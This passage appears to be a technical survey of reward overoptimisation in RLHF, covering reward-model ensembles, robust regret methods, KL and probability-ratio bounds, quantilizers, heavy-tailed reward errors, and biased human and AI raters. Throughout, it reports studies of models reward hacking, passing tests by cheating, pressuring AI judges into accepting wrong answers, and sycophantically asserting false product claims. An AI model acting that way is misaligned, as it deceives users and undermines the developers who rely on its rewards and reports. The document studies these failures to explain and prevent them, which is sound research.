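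In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. A curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve proportional to ln M did almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

The theory explains why true reward plateaus better than it explains why true reward falls. It treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, and its ideal proxy is the average true reward of each response given the data. Optimising that proxy harder can increase KL divergence without raising expected true reward, but it can't reduce expected true reward. True reward falls only if the proxy systematically overestimates the responses it scores highly, and the formula has no term for that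 error.

A developer can sometimes predict the start of the curve. When β is large, the change in true reward is approximately Cov(true reward, proxy reward)/β, with the covariance taken under the reference policy. The covariance is 0.40 when the proxy overrates D and only 0.04 when it overrates C. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to predict, before any of its 54 training runs, how deliberate edits to a reward model would alter a policy. The forecasts explained 82% of the changes in length and formatting after 200 steps. They also ranked the edits almost perfectly by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 that ranking had reversed. So this covariance is useful for choosing between reward models early on, but it can't show where the peak is.

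### Averaging several reward models

A natural remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, with n models, the expected loss in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the models are independent draws and that, for every response, their errors average to zero.

To see how much the second assumption matters, suppose each model's error on C is +3 or −3 with equal probability. At β = 0.5, training on one such model gives an expected true reward of 1.10, and training on the average of ten gives 1.75, close to the ideal 1.80. If instead every model overrates C by 3, the true reward is 0.38 no matter how many models are averaged. Real ensembles fall between these cases. If half of each model's mean-square error is shared by all the models, averaging 100 of them reduces the root-mean-square error by only 29%.

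Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but even the better kind did not eliminate reward hacking, because all its members made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators improved at first. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell.

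Disagreement between the models is not a reliable warning either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) divides their errors into those they share and those specific to each model. Averaging removes only the model-specific errors, and disagreement reveals only those. If every model overrates C by exactly 3, the models agree about C and the error goes unnoticed.

### Guarding against a set of possible rewards

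Another remedy is to guard against the worst reward in a chosen set instead of assuming that errors cancel. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Liu and Blanchet allow the true scores for each prompt to differ from the proxy's by at most δ in total across all responses. Standard robust training would choose the policy with the highest average reward under the worst reward in this set. They instead minimise worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the chosen policy's average reward and that of the best policy if the reward had been known. Their method uses no KL penalty.

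The true reward is at a distance of exactly 3 from the proxy that overrates C. If the developer sets δ = 2, the method answers C 75% of the time and A 25%, and guarantees a regret of at most 0.75 for every reward in the set. The true reward is outside the set, and the actual regret is 1.5. With δ = 3, the method answers C 67% of the time and A 33%, and the guaranteed and actual regret are both 1.33. The guarantee is now valid, but the average true reward is 0.67, still below the reference policy's 1.07. Standard robust training with δ = 3 gets an average true reward of 1, because the true reward happens to be the worst case it optimizes for.

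In the team's tests on real models, minimising regret reached a peak gold reward of 1.43 during training, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for standard robust training. A developer without access to a gold reward would not know when to stop training to get these peaks.

No theorem determines how large δ should be. The budget covers the total error across all responses, so a proxy that is wrong by 0.1 on each of 1,000 responses is already at a distance of 100. Choosing a very large δ to be safe doesn't work, because the exact solution then approaches equal probability for every possible response. In the four-response example, that solution would give the dangerous answer about 25% of the time. A language model would produce random text.

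## How much protection comes from staying close to the starting model?

The remedies so far are meant to improve the reward or allow for errors in it. A limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy gives some protection however bad the reward is, because it restricts how often the policy can do things that the reference policy rarely does. But at a divergence of 10 nats, a kind of response that the reference policy gives one time in a million can make up three quarters of the new policy's output.

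### Limiting the probability of any event

Pick any set of responses, such as those that give working instructions for a weapon. Let q be its probability under π_ref and p its probability under the trained policy. The KL divergence then splits into three parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = k(p, q) + p · (KL inside the set) + (1 − p) · (KL outside the set),

where k(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

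The first part, k(p, q), is the divergence that would remain if we recorded only whether each response fell in the set. The other parts can't be negative, so k(p, q) can't exceed the total. This is the two-outcome form of the data-processing inequality, which says that merging outcomes never increases a divergence. For a given KL budget, the largest p for which k(p, q) stays within the budget is therefore the highest probability that any policy within the budget can give the set, whatever reward the developer used.

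| KL budget (nats) | Limit for a one-in-a-million event | Limit for a one-in-a-billion event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |
| 20 | 100% | 97% |

A policy can reach any of these limits by multiplying the starting model's probabilities by one factor for responses in the set and by another factor for all other responses. Rarity gives little protection, because the distance a policy must move from the starting model to make an event common grows only with the logarithm of 1/q.

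Training may also produce the dangerous answer, D, much less often than the distance limit allows. When the proxy overrated D, the exact optimum at β = 0.5 was 0.81 nats from the reference policy. A policy that far from the reference could give D up to 31% of the time, but the optimal policy gave it 17% of the time.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use Pinsker's inequality, a simpler bound under which no event's probability can change by more than √(KL/2). This bound is much weaker for rare events, since a KL divergence of 0.1 nats allows a change of up to 22 percentage points. They point out that a KL penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction, and limits harm only relative to the reference policy's rate. If the reference policy does harm 5% of the time, a policy with zero divergence from it does too.

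The same inequality limits how much the gap between average proxy reward and average true reward can change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows that if the proxy's error varies over a range of width M, the gap can change by at most M · √(KL/2). When the proxy overrates the flattering falsehood, C, by 3, the exact optimum at β = 0.5 is 0.94 nats from the reference policy. The gap can then widen by at most 2.05, and it actually widens by 1.81.

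Developers often set the penalty weight β instead of a divergence budget. If a policy scores at least as well on J as the reference policy, its divergence is at most its gain in proxy reward divided by β. Moya and colleagues derive this limit for idealised training on pass-or-fail rewards, where the gain can't exceed the share of responses that failed at the start. If 30% passed at the start and β is 0.05, the limit is 14 nats. That is enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain, which takes ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats.

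### Small amounts per token add up

The divergence of a whole response from the starting model is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. An average of 0.01 nats per token can shift a single 50–50 choice only to 57–43, but over 2,000 tokens it adds up to 20 nats. That is enough to make an event certain when its probability under the starting model was one in 485 million. Keeping a one-in-a-million event to at most 1.2% over the same length would require an average of about 0.00005 nats per token.

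A small average divergence can also hide large changes on a few prompts. A policy that matches the reference on 99% of prompts and diverges from it by 10 nats on the other 1% has an average divergence of 0.1 nats. On that 1%, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference can reach a probability of 76%.

Some developers drop the KL penalty and rely on clipping, which restricts how much each token's probability can change in one update. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) derives a limit on the divergence from the previous policy, assuming that clipping actually keeps every token's ratio of new to old probability between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and 2,000 tokens, the limit is 446 nats per update. This limit rules out almost nothing, although small updates move the policy much less.

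### Capping the probability ratio

A stronger restriction caps the ratio π/π_ref for every response. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design with such a cap, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents as a safer alternative to maximisers for limited tasks. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction f, and samples from these in proportion to π_ref. With f = 1%, it multiplies the probability of each response it keeps by 100 and never gives any of the others. No event can become more than 100 times as likely, so an event that had a one-in-a-million chance under π_ref has at most a 0.01% chance.

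The cap also limits average harm. If we assign each response a harm of zero or more, the quantilizer's average harm is at most 100 times the reference policy's, even when a few responses are catastrophic.

The KL divergence of this quantilizer is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of the same size protects far less, because it lets a policy enormously raise the probability of a few rare responses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) places such limits on a single scale, the Rényi divergences. KL is the divergence of order 1, the logarithm of the coverage coefficient is order 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio is infinite order. The quantilizer meets all the limits in this table exactly.

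| Limit on the policy | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Coverage coefficient of 100 | 1% |
| Ratio of 100 for every response | 0.01% |

Best-of-N also has a ratio cap. It can return a response from a given set only if at least one of the N samples is in that set, so it makes no event more than N times as likely as it is under the starting model.

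A cap helps against errors on rare responses. With the proxy that overrates D, a quantilizer with f = 10% gives D 10% of the time and the correct answer, A, the rest of the time. Its average true reward is 1.5, while the KL-regularised optimum with the same proxy peaks at about 1.31. But C is common, with a reference probability of 19%. If the proxy overrates C, the same quantilizer always gives C, and average true reward falls from 1.07 to 0.

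A bounded reward also caps the ratio at exp(range/β), but only at the exact optimum. The range is the highest possible proxy reward minus the lowest. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a β of about 0.22 matches the quantilizer's cap of 100, while a β of 0.1 raises the cap to about 22,000. A developer can enforce the range by clipping the proxy reward, even without knowing whether it is accurate.

When rewards are rare, the same cap limits the benefit of training. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R, and only a fraction s of the reference policy's responses get a nonzero reward. *SAGE* (2026) proves that the optimal policy's probability of any event then differs from the reference policy's by at most (exp(R/β) − 1) · s. With R = 1, β = 0.2 and s = 1 in 10,000, the maximum difference is about 1.5 percentage points.

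*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that when rewards are pass-or-fail, β doesn't affect the mix of accepted answers to a prompt. If 20% of the reference policy's answers pass a test and 5% of those pass by cheating, then 5% of the exact optimum's accepted answers also pass by cheating, at every β. As β falls towards zero, nearly every answer passes, so the share of all answers that cheat rises from 1% under the reference policy towards a maximum of 5%.

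Real training can do worse than this. Moya and colleagues show that when prompts share parameters, gradient training can raise the share of cheating among accepted answers, and may lower the number of correct answers even as more answers pass. They also prove that no correction based only on the policy and the test results can guarantee less cheating without losing correct answers. A KL penalty is such a correction, because it would stay the same if the correct and cheating answers were swapped.

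### When the proxy correlates with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee about true reward by assuming that the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations under π_ref. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². A new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), where χ² is the coverage coefficient minus 1. Any further gain in the proxy has to come from the true reward, so

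gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The proxy that overrated D had a correlation of 0.70 with the true reward. The next table compares the guarantee, converted back to ordinary reward units, with what happens at the exact optimum.

| β | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | +0.11 | +0.17 |
| 1 | 0.54 | +0.17 | +0.24 |
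| 0.5 | 3.32 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

A developer who knew r could have stopped near β = 1. But r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which nobody observes, and small errors in r change the guarantee a lot. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives response E once in a million answers, the proxy overrates E by 13, and r is 0.9999. With the exact r, the guarantee for the optimum at β = 0.5 is a change of −3.9, which is almost exactly the actual change. A sample of 10,000 responses would probably miss E and give r = 1, and the guarantee would then be a gain of 8.6.

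Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising √χ² instead of KL, as χPO does in a different form. They tested both penalties in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and insulin dosing, in a small grid world, and in RLHF with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. In RLHF, the reference policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The team also used the true reward to choose the best penalty weight, which a developer couldn't do.

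In the experiments, changing what the penalty measured had a larger effect. RLHF usually penalises a policy for making different choices from the reference policy in each situation. In a task with many steps, small differences in choices can lead to very different situations. In the insulin simulation, the best KL penalty on choices left true reward at −73.4 (in thousands), slightly below the reference policy's −72.6. A χ² penalty on how often the policy reached each combination of situation and action raised it to −47.6. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but not for an agent that uses tools over many turns.

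### Errors with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is almost zero, if the proxy's errors have heavy tails. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at).

Suppose the reference policy π_ref earns a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion and average 1,500. A policy that earns such rewards 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like π_ref, raises its average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from π_ref. A policy that instead earns rewards above a million 0.1% of the time raises its average by about 1,500 with a divergence of 0.034 nats. By earning larger rewards less often, a policy can push its average proxy reward as high as we like while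 its KL divergence approaches zero. The sum Z is infinite, so J has no maximum and π* does not exist at any β.

Light tails prevent this. If the starting model's chance of earning a reward above t were e^(−t), earning rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases would require a KL divergence of 9.9 nats from the starting model.

If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no divergence from π_ref must have almost the same average true reward. Kwa and colleagues call enormous proxy reward with no real improvement catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Such a policy would look like π_ref in nearly every sample. If the true reward also had a heavy tail on the negative side, the rare exceptions could do serious damage.

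Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true reward of the exact optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided that the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and that the true reward has no upper limit.

Independence is essential here, and it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and only responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have any error, with a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then nearly all belong to these mediocre responses. Selecting ever higher scores brings the average true reward towards 1, where it stops. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses high scores favour the better ones.)

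To see which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used the models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores on Llama's text were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier, but consistent with a light tail.

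Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for high-scoring text with a method developed to attack models' safeguards. Llama's log-probability for the best sequence was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. In catastrophic Goodhart, a policy gains a large reward while staying close to the starting model, and the sequences this search found did not allow that.

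Light tails in these models do not show that RLHF works because of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall in their experiments, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the true reward, so that responses with large errors also tend to be bad. They add that training need not find the policies their theorem proves exist, and that a search can't cover all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Rewards based on real outcomes, such as trading profits, may well have heavy tails. Clipping such a reward would remove the problem but also make the agent indifferent to very large losses.

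To create heavy tails, Zhang and colleagues raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the ranking but exaggerates the extremes. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores and used a stronger reward model to supply the gold score. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. Their theorem limits how much the proxy reward can gain for a given Rényi divergence from the starting model, which rules out runaway proxy scores. It does not guarantee that the true reward improves, and it does not cover tails as heavy as 1/t³. Capping the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the starting model's gives a limit for any tail if rewards are never negative. A cap of 100, for example, limits the average reward to 100 times its starting value.

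### Close to a person, or close to a prediction of one?

All these limits depend on the reference policy's probabilities, so they protect us only from things it rarely does. The reference policy is a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to such a model protects us much less than staying close to the people themselves.

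Good prediction makes KL(person ‖ model) small. Safety calls for a small KL(policy ‖ person), which is not guaranteed even if KL(policy ‖ model) is also small. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and the model gives it a 1% chance. The divergence of the person from the model can be as small as 0.01 nats. A policy within 1 nat of the model can take the action up to 36% of the time, and its divergence from the person is then infinite.

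A careful predictor has to leave such gaps, because it can't rule out behaviour it has had no chance to observe. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that imitates the person, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues the highest reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so if the second program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy can then wait for the event and switch to near-maximal reward with a total divergence from the predictor of about 14 nats, however long it continues afterwards.

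More training data helps very little. It makes unprecedented events harder to describe, which raises the penalty for the switch, but the penalty for switching at the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The team tested part of this argument with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model without any alignment training. One copy played a student in a conversation. The policy being trained played the teacher, with the same Mixtral model as its starting point and reference. Its reward was a small sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The architecture enforced a total KL budget for the conversation, so β did not need tuning. The team trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it had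 learned too little.

The teachers with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and the student tends to reply with nothing when the teacher does. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because once a conversation has several empty turns, Mixtral predicts more of them. The teachers with 10 nats did the same less consistently. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower.

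GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts and rated the untrained model above the 20-nat teachers 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat teachers 84.7% of the time. If a policy always does something while staying within 10 nats of the reference policy, the reference policy must do it in at least one in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers stay silent through a conversation even that often, so they conclude that the trained policy is probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral.

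The experiment covers only one task with a crude reward, and a silent teacher is hardly dangerous. Mixtral is also not the idealised predictor in the theorem. But the experiment supports the step that matters most for KL budgets, that a policy can use part of its budget to enter a simple pattern and then follow it with almost no further KL divergence.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the behaviour of the person it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives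 an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person, and can't do anything that the person would never do.

The set contains the true explanation with high probability if the developer makes it large enough, but a larger set leads to more requests for help. Cohen and others proved earlier that these requests become rare over time. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, so nobody has tested the proposal experimentally. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the team is reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble includes all the explanations that matter.

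## What if the raters are mistaken, biased or divided?

Staying close to the starting model limits the damage from a wrong reward, but much of the error in a reward comes from the raters. Random mistakes weaken the signal in the comparisons, and collecting more data makes up for that. If raters tend to make the same mistake, more data only makes the learned reward reflect that mistake more precisely.

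Suppose raters press the wrong button on 20% of comparisons, regardless of the responses' content. A response with a reward lead of 1 then wins 64% of the time instead of 73%. It still wins most comparisons, and more data makes that clearer. The fitted lead shrinks from 1 to 0.57, which has much the same effect as raising β, and a developer who knows the 20% rate can correct for it. Now suppose raters choose the flattering falsehood, C, over the correct answer, A, 60% of the time. With enough data, the reward model scores C above A by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At β = 0.5, exact optimisation then multiplies the odds of C against A by 2.25, whereas using the true rewards would have divided them by 55.

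### Human raters

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after swapping some of the labels at random. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For one with 2 billion, it halved when 33% were wrong. Accuracy hardly changed, and swapping 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice.

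Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, the reward signal stayed largely intact, but swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Real mistakes probably resemble the second case more, since people are most likely to go wrong on close calls.

Swapping half of the labels turns the data into pure noise, but the smaller reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length. Wu used reward models trained on corrupted labels to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The model trained on pure noise picked responses that were no better than random ones, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels, yet its own scores for its picks kept rising with the number of candidates.

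In a separate experiment, 50 online participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained each choice. On some trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these swaps, which suggests that many of their preferences were weak. An unnoticed swap doesn't mean the original label was wrong, because an ordinary labelling site would have recorded the original choice, and the participants could no longer see the two responses side by side. The same participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

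### AI judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as the rater because it is cheaper and faster than people. The model can supply millions of labels, but they all reflect its biases.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges and found that most preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Three of the judges favoured length even when the extra text was filler. Claude and GPT-4o penalised filler but still rewarded more complete answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) examined judges that handle images as well as text. Response length swayed these judges more than response order, and they tended to score their own outputs higher, which is a problem if the judge and the policy come from the same model family.

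Wu also tested how firmly fifteen AI judges held to their choices. When told calmly that they had chosen the other response, nine of them went along at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When explicitly pressured to change their minds, the thirteen judges with clean data gave in at a median rate of 91%. In a normal labelling pipeline, the judge gives one verdict and faces no pressure. But a policy in training writes the text that the judge reads, so it can learn to apply pressure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the policy learned to write formulaic reasoning that led its evaluator to answer "Yes" to wrong solutions.

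### Learning to please the raters

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how a bias towards sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, passes from the labels to the policy. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can make the reward model favour agreement. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of agreement winning these comparisons is positive.

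Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower reward than the average correction. Suppose an agreeing response beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but beats a tenth, excellent one only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds is −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N became more sycophantic as N grew, and on the rest it became less so.

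In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a larger effect in a simulated shop. Users asked an assistant about a product feature but could see only the price. After RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, Llama 3 8B claimed that a product had the feature in 84.5% of cases where the assistant had no information about it, up from 20.9%. Where the assistant knew that the feature was missing or poor, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions suggest that it could still identify the facts but had stopped reporting them. The test was designed to encourage unfounded claims, since it always concerned the cheapest product, and the reward came before a buyer could discover the truth.

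Evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead careful raters is weaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that training made models better at convincing people who had 3 to 10 minutes to check an answer, but no better at the tasks. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) found serious faults in the set-up. In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that the policy could not have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases, and the reward model never saw the story. With a newer model, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The re-examination covered only one of the original settings and did not repeat the tests on people. It acknowledges that optimising human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. That incentive matters most when, as in the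 faulty set-up, the judge can't check an answer and can reward only how convincing it sounds.

### Two worlds with almost the same labels

In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) studies how many comparisons it would take to learn what is right on the few prompts where raters are unreliable. The paper considers two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only on a fraction α of prompts, the hard ones, where the best response in one world is the wrong response in the other. Suppose raters pick a given response to a hard prompt with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. The learner has to choose a policy without knowing which world it is in.

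Labels on the other prompts are no help, because they follow the same distribution in both worlds. The evidence from one label on a hard prompt is the KL divergence between its two possible distributions:

κ(ε) = 4ε · artanh(2ε), which is about 8ε² when ε is small.

So n comparisons give at most n · α · κ(ε) nats of evidence. Let γ be the average reward lost by using the best policy for the wrong world. Gaikwad shows that in at least one of the worlds, any learner's expected shortfall is at least

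(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ(ε)).

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, κ is about 0.02, so one nat of information takes about 5,000 comparisons. After that many comparisons, the shortfall is still at least 9% of γ. If ε is 0.005, one nat takes about 500,000 comparisons. At ε = 0, raters are equally likely to pick either answer on the hard prompts in both worlds, so no amount of data helps.

The proof's premises are flawed. Gaikwad defines ε by how often raters favour the truly better response, which is 55% of the time in the first world and 45% in the second. But response 1 is better in the first world and worse in the second, so raters pick it 55% of the time in both. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and no amount of data would reveal which world they came from. The lower bound still holds but is far too low.

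The formula for κ applies only if the labels differ between the two worlds, as in the version above. There, raters lean slightly towards the better response in each world, so the calculation shows how slowly weak evidence builds up. Biased raters are a harder problem, because their labels can be the same whether they are right or wrong.

A learner that knows which prompts are hard can ignore the rest and needs only about 50 labels per nat, although finding 50 hard prompts still means drawing about 5,000 unless somebody can write them on request. Without that knowledge, if the other labels are evenly split, the learner has to detect an overall lean of 0.05 percentage points, which takes about 500,000 labels per nat. With a perfect detector of hard prompts, Gaikwad's procedure reduces the expected shortfall to 1% of γ using about 920 labels from 92,000 prompts. But this works only if the labels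 on hard prompts lean the right way. Otherwise the developer also needs better raters for those prompts.

### One reward for a divided population

Raters can all be right about what they want and still want different things. Suppose users ask for a suggestion for a day out, and the choice is between a museum and a beach. For 40% of users, the museum has a utility of 1 and the beach 0. For the other 60%, the beach has a utility of 0.5 and the museum 0. The museum has the higher average utility, 0.4 against 0.3.

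If each user follows a Bradley–Terry model, they prefer one option to another with probability σ(s · utility gap), where s measures how decisive users are. If someone with a utility gap of 1 picks the worse option 1% of the time, s is ln 99, or about 4.6. The beach then wins about 55% of comparisons, so a single reward fitted to the pooled labels wrongly ranks it above the museum, as does DPO. The museum's supporters care twice as much, but their choices are only slightly more consistent (99% against 91%), so the labels barely reflect the difference.

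Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. An alignment method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach, divided by what the method's policy achieves, in the worst case over populations. Even with unlimited data, if each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

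F = (s/4) / (σ(s) − ½).

F is the steepest slope of the logistic curve divided by its average slope over a utility gap of 1. At s = 4.6, F is 2.34, so the best possible guarantee is 43% of the achievable utility. F is larger when users are more decisive, because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

| Method | Distortion at s = 4.6, no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
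| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | Above 2.34, at most 5.50 | Can grow exponentially with s |

Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward, looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the KL limit. Those policies include the one with the highest average utility. Applying straight-line bounds on the logistic curve to a win rate of at least half against that policy gives the factor F.

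RLHF does worse under a KL limit because its reward may come mostly from comparisons with a response that the policy can rarely give. Suppose the choices now include a hike, and 96% of users give the hike a utility of 1, the beach 0.22 and the museum 0, while the other 4% want only the museum. The museum wins 4.9% of its comparisons with the hike, and the beach wins 4.6%, so the museum gets a higher reward if nearly all comparisons involve the hike. Suppose also that the reference policy splits its answers between the museum and the beach and suggests the hike so rarely that no policy within the limit can suggest it often. RLHF then nearly always suggests the museum, which has an average utility of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the beach.

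The bounds assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that all users share the same s, and that the policy can be any distribution within the KL limit. The exponential case also requires the compared responses to come from a very different distribution from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the two distributions match. If the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at any s. Even low distortion would protect only users' average utility, so a policy could achieve it while treating a minority badly.

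### Judging by expected consequences

Raters may also prefer a step because of what they expect to follow. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that such preferences can lead to the worst possible policy. Their example has three states: waiting (reward 0), preparing (reward −1) and reaching the goal (a large reward, here 20). An agent that tries to move from waiting to preparing succeeds 1 time in 15. From preparing, it can stay or move on to the goal, which sends it back to waiting. Always moving on earns an average of 1.12 per step, while the worst policy, preparing forever, earns −1.

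Suppose raters compare pairs of single steps from the same state and judge each step by the value of the state it leads to, which includes all the reward they expect later if the agent acts optimally. Standard reward learning assumes that raters judge only the reward collected so far, so it mistakes these values for rewards. With unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. If the learned reward for waiting is set to 0, preparing gets 16.8 and the goal gets 18.9. An agent can earn 16.8 per step by preparing forever, compared with 2.1 per step for moving on. Optimising the learned reward exactly therefore gives the worst true result, even though the raters were right about which steps were useful.

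A much smaller error would have the same effect, since any score above 1.25 for preparing would be enough if the other two scores were correct. The problem arises when the goal is hard to revisit but a useful step towards it is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder and never fetched the key. An agent that acts over many steps can collect a reward repeatedly, unlike a chatbot that gives one response and receives one score. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, which would discourage the agent from staying put whenever the reference policy would move on.

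### Can better feedback fix this?

One reply is to model how raters actually choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) assumes that they judge behaviour by regret, or how far each action falls short of the best one available. If that is right and the data are exhaustive, fitting this model identifies the optimal policies, whereas fitting a model based on summed reward may not. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if a developer treats choices based on regret as if they were based on reward. The learned score is then 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the three-state example, preparing for another step would score −2.12 and moving on would score 0, so the agent would move on. Marklund and colleagues note that agents did poorly in some tests when the learned score only approximated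 these values.

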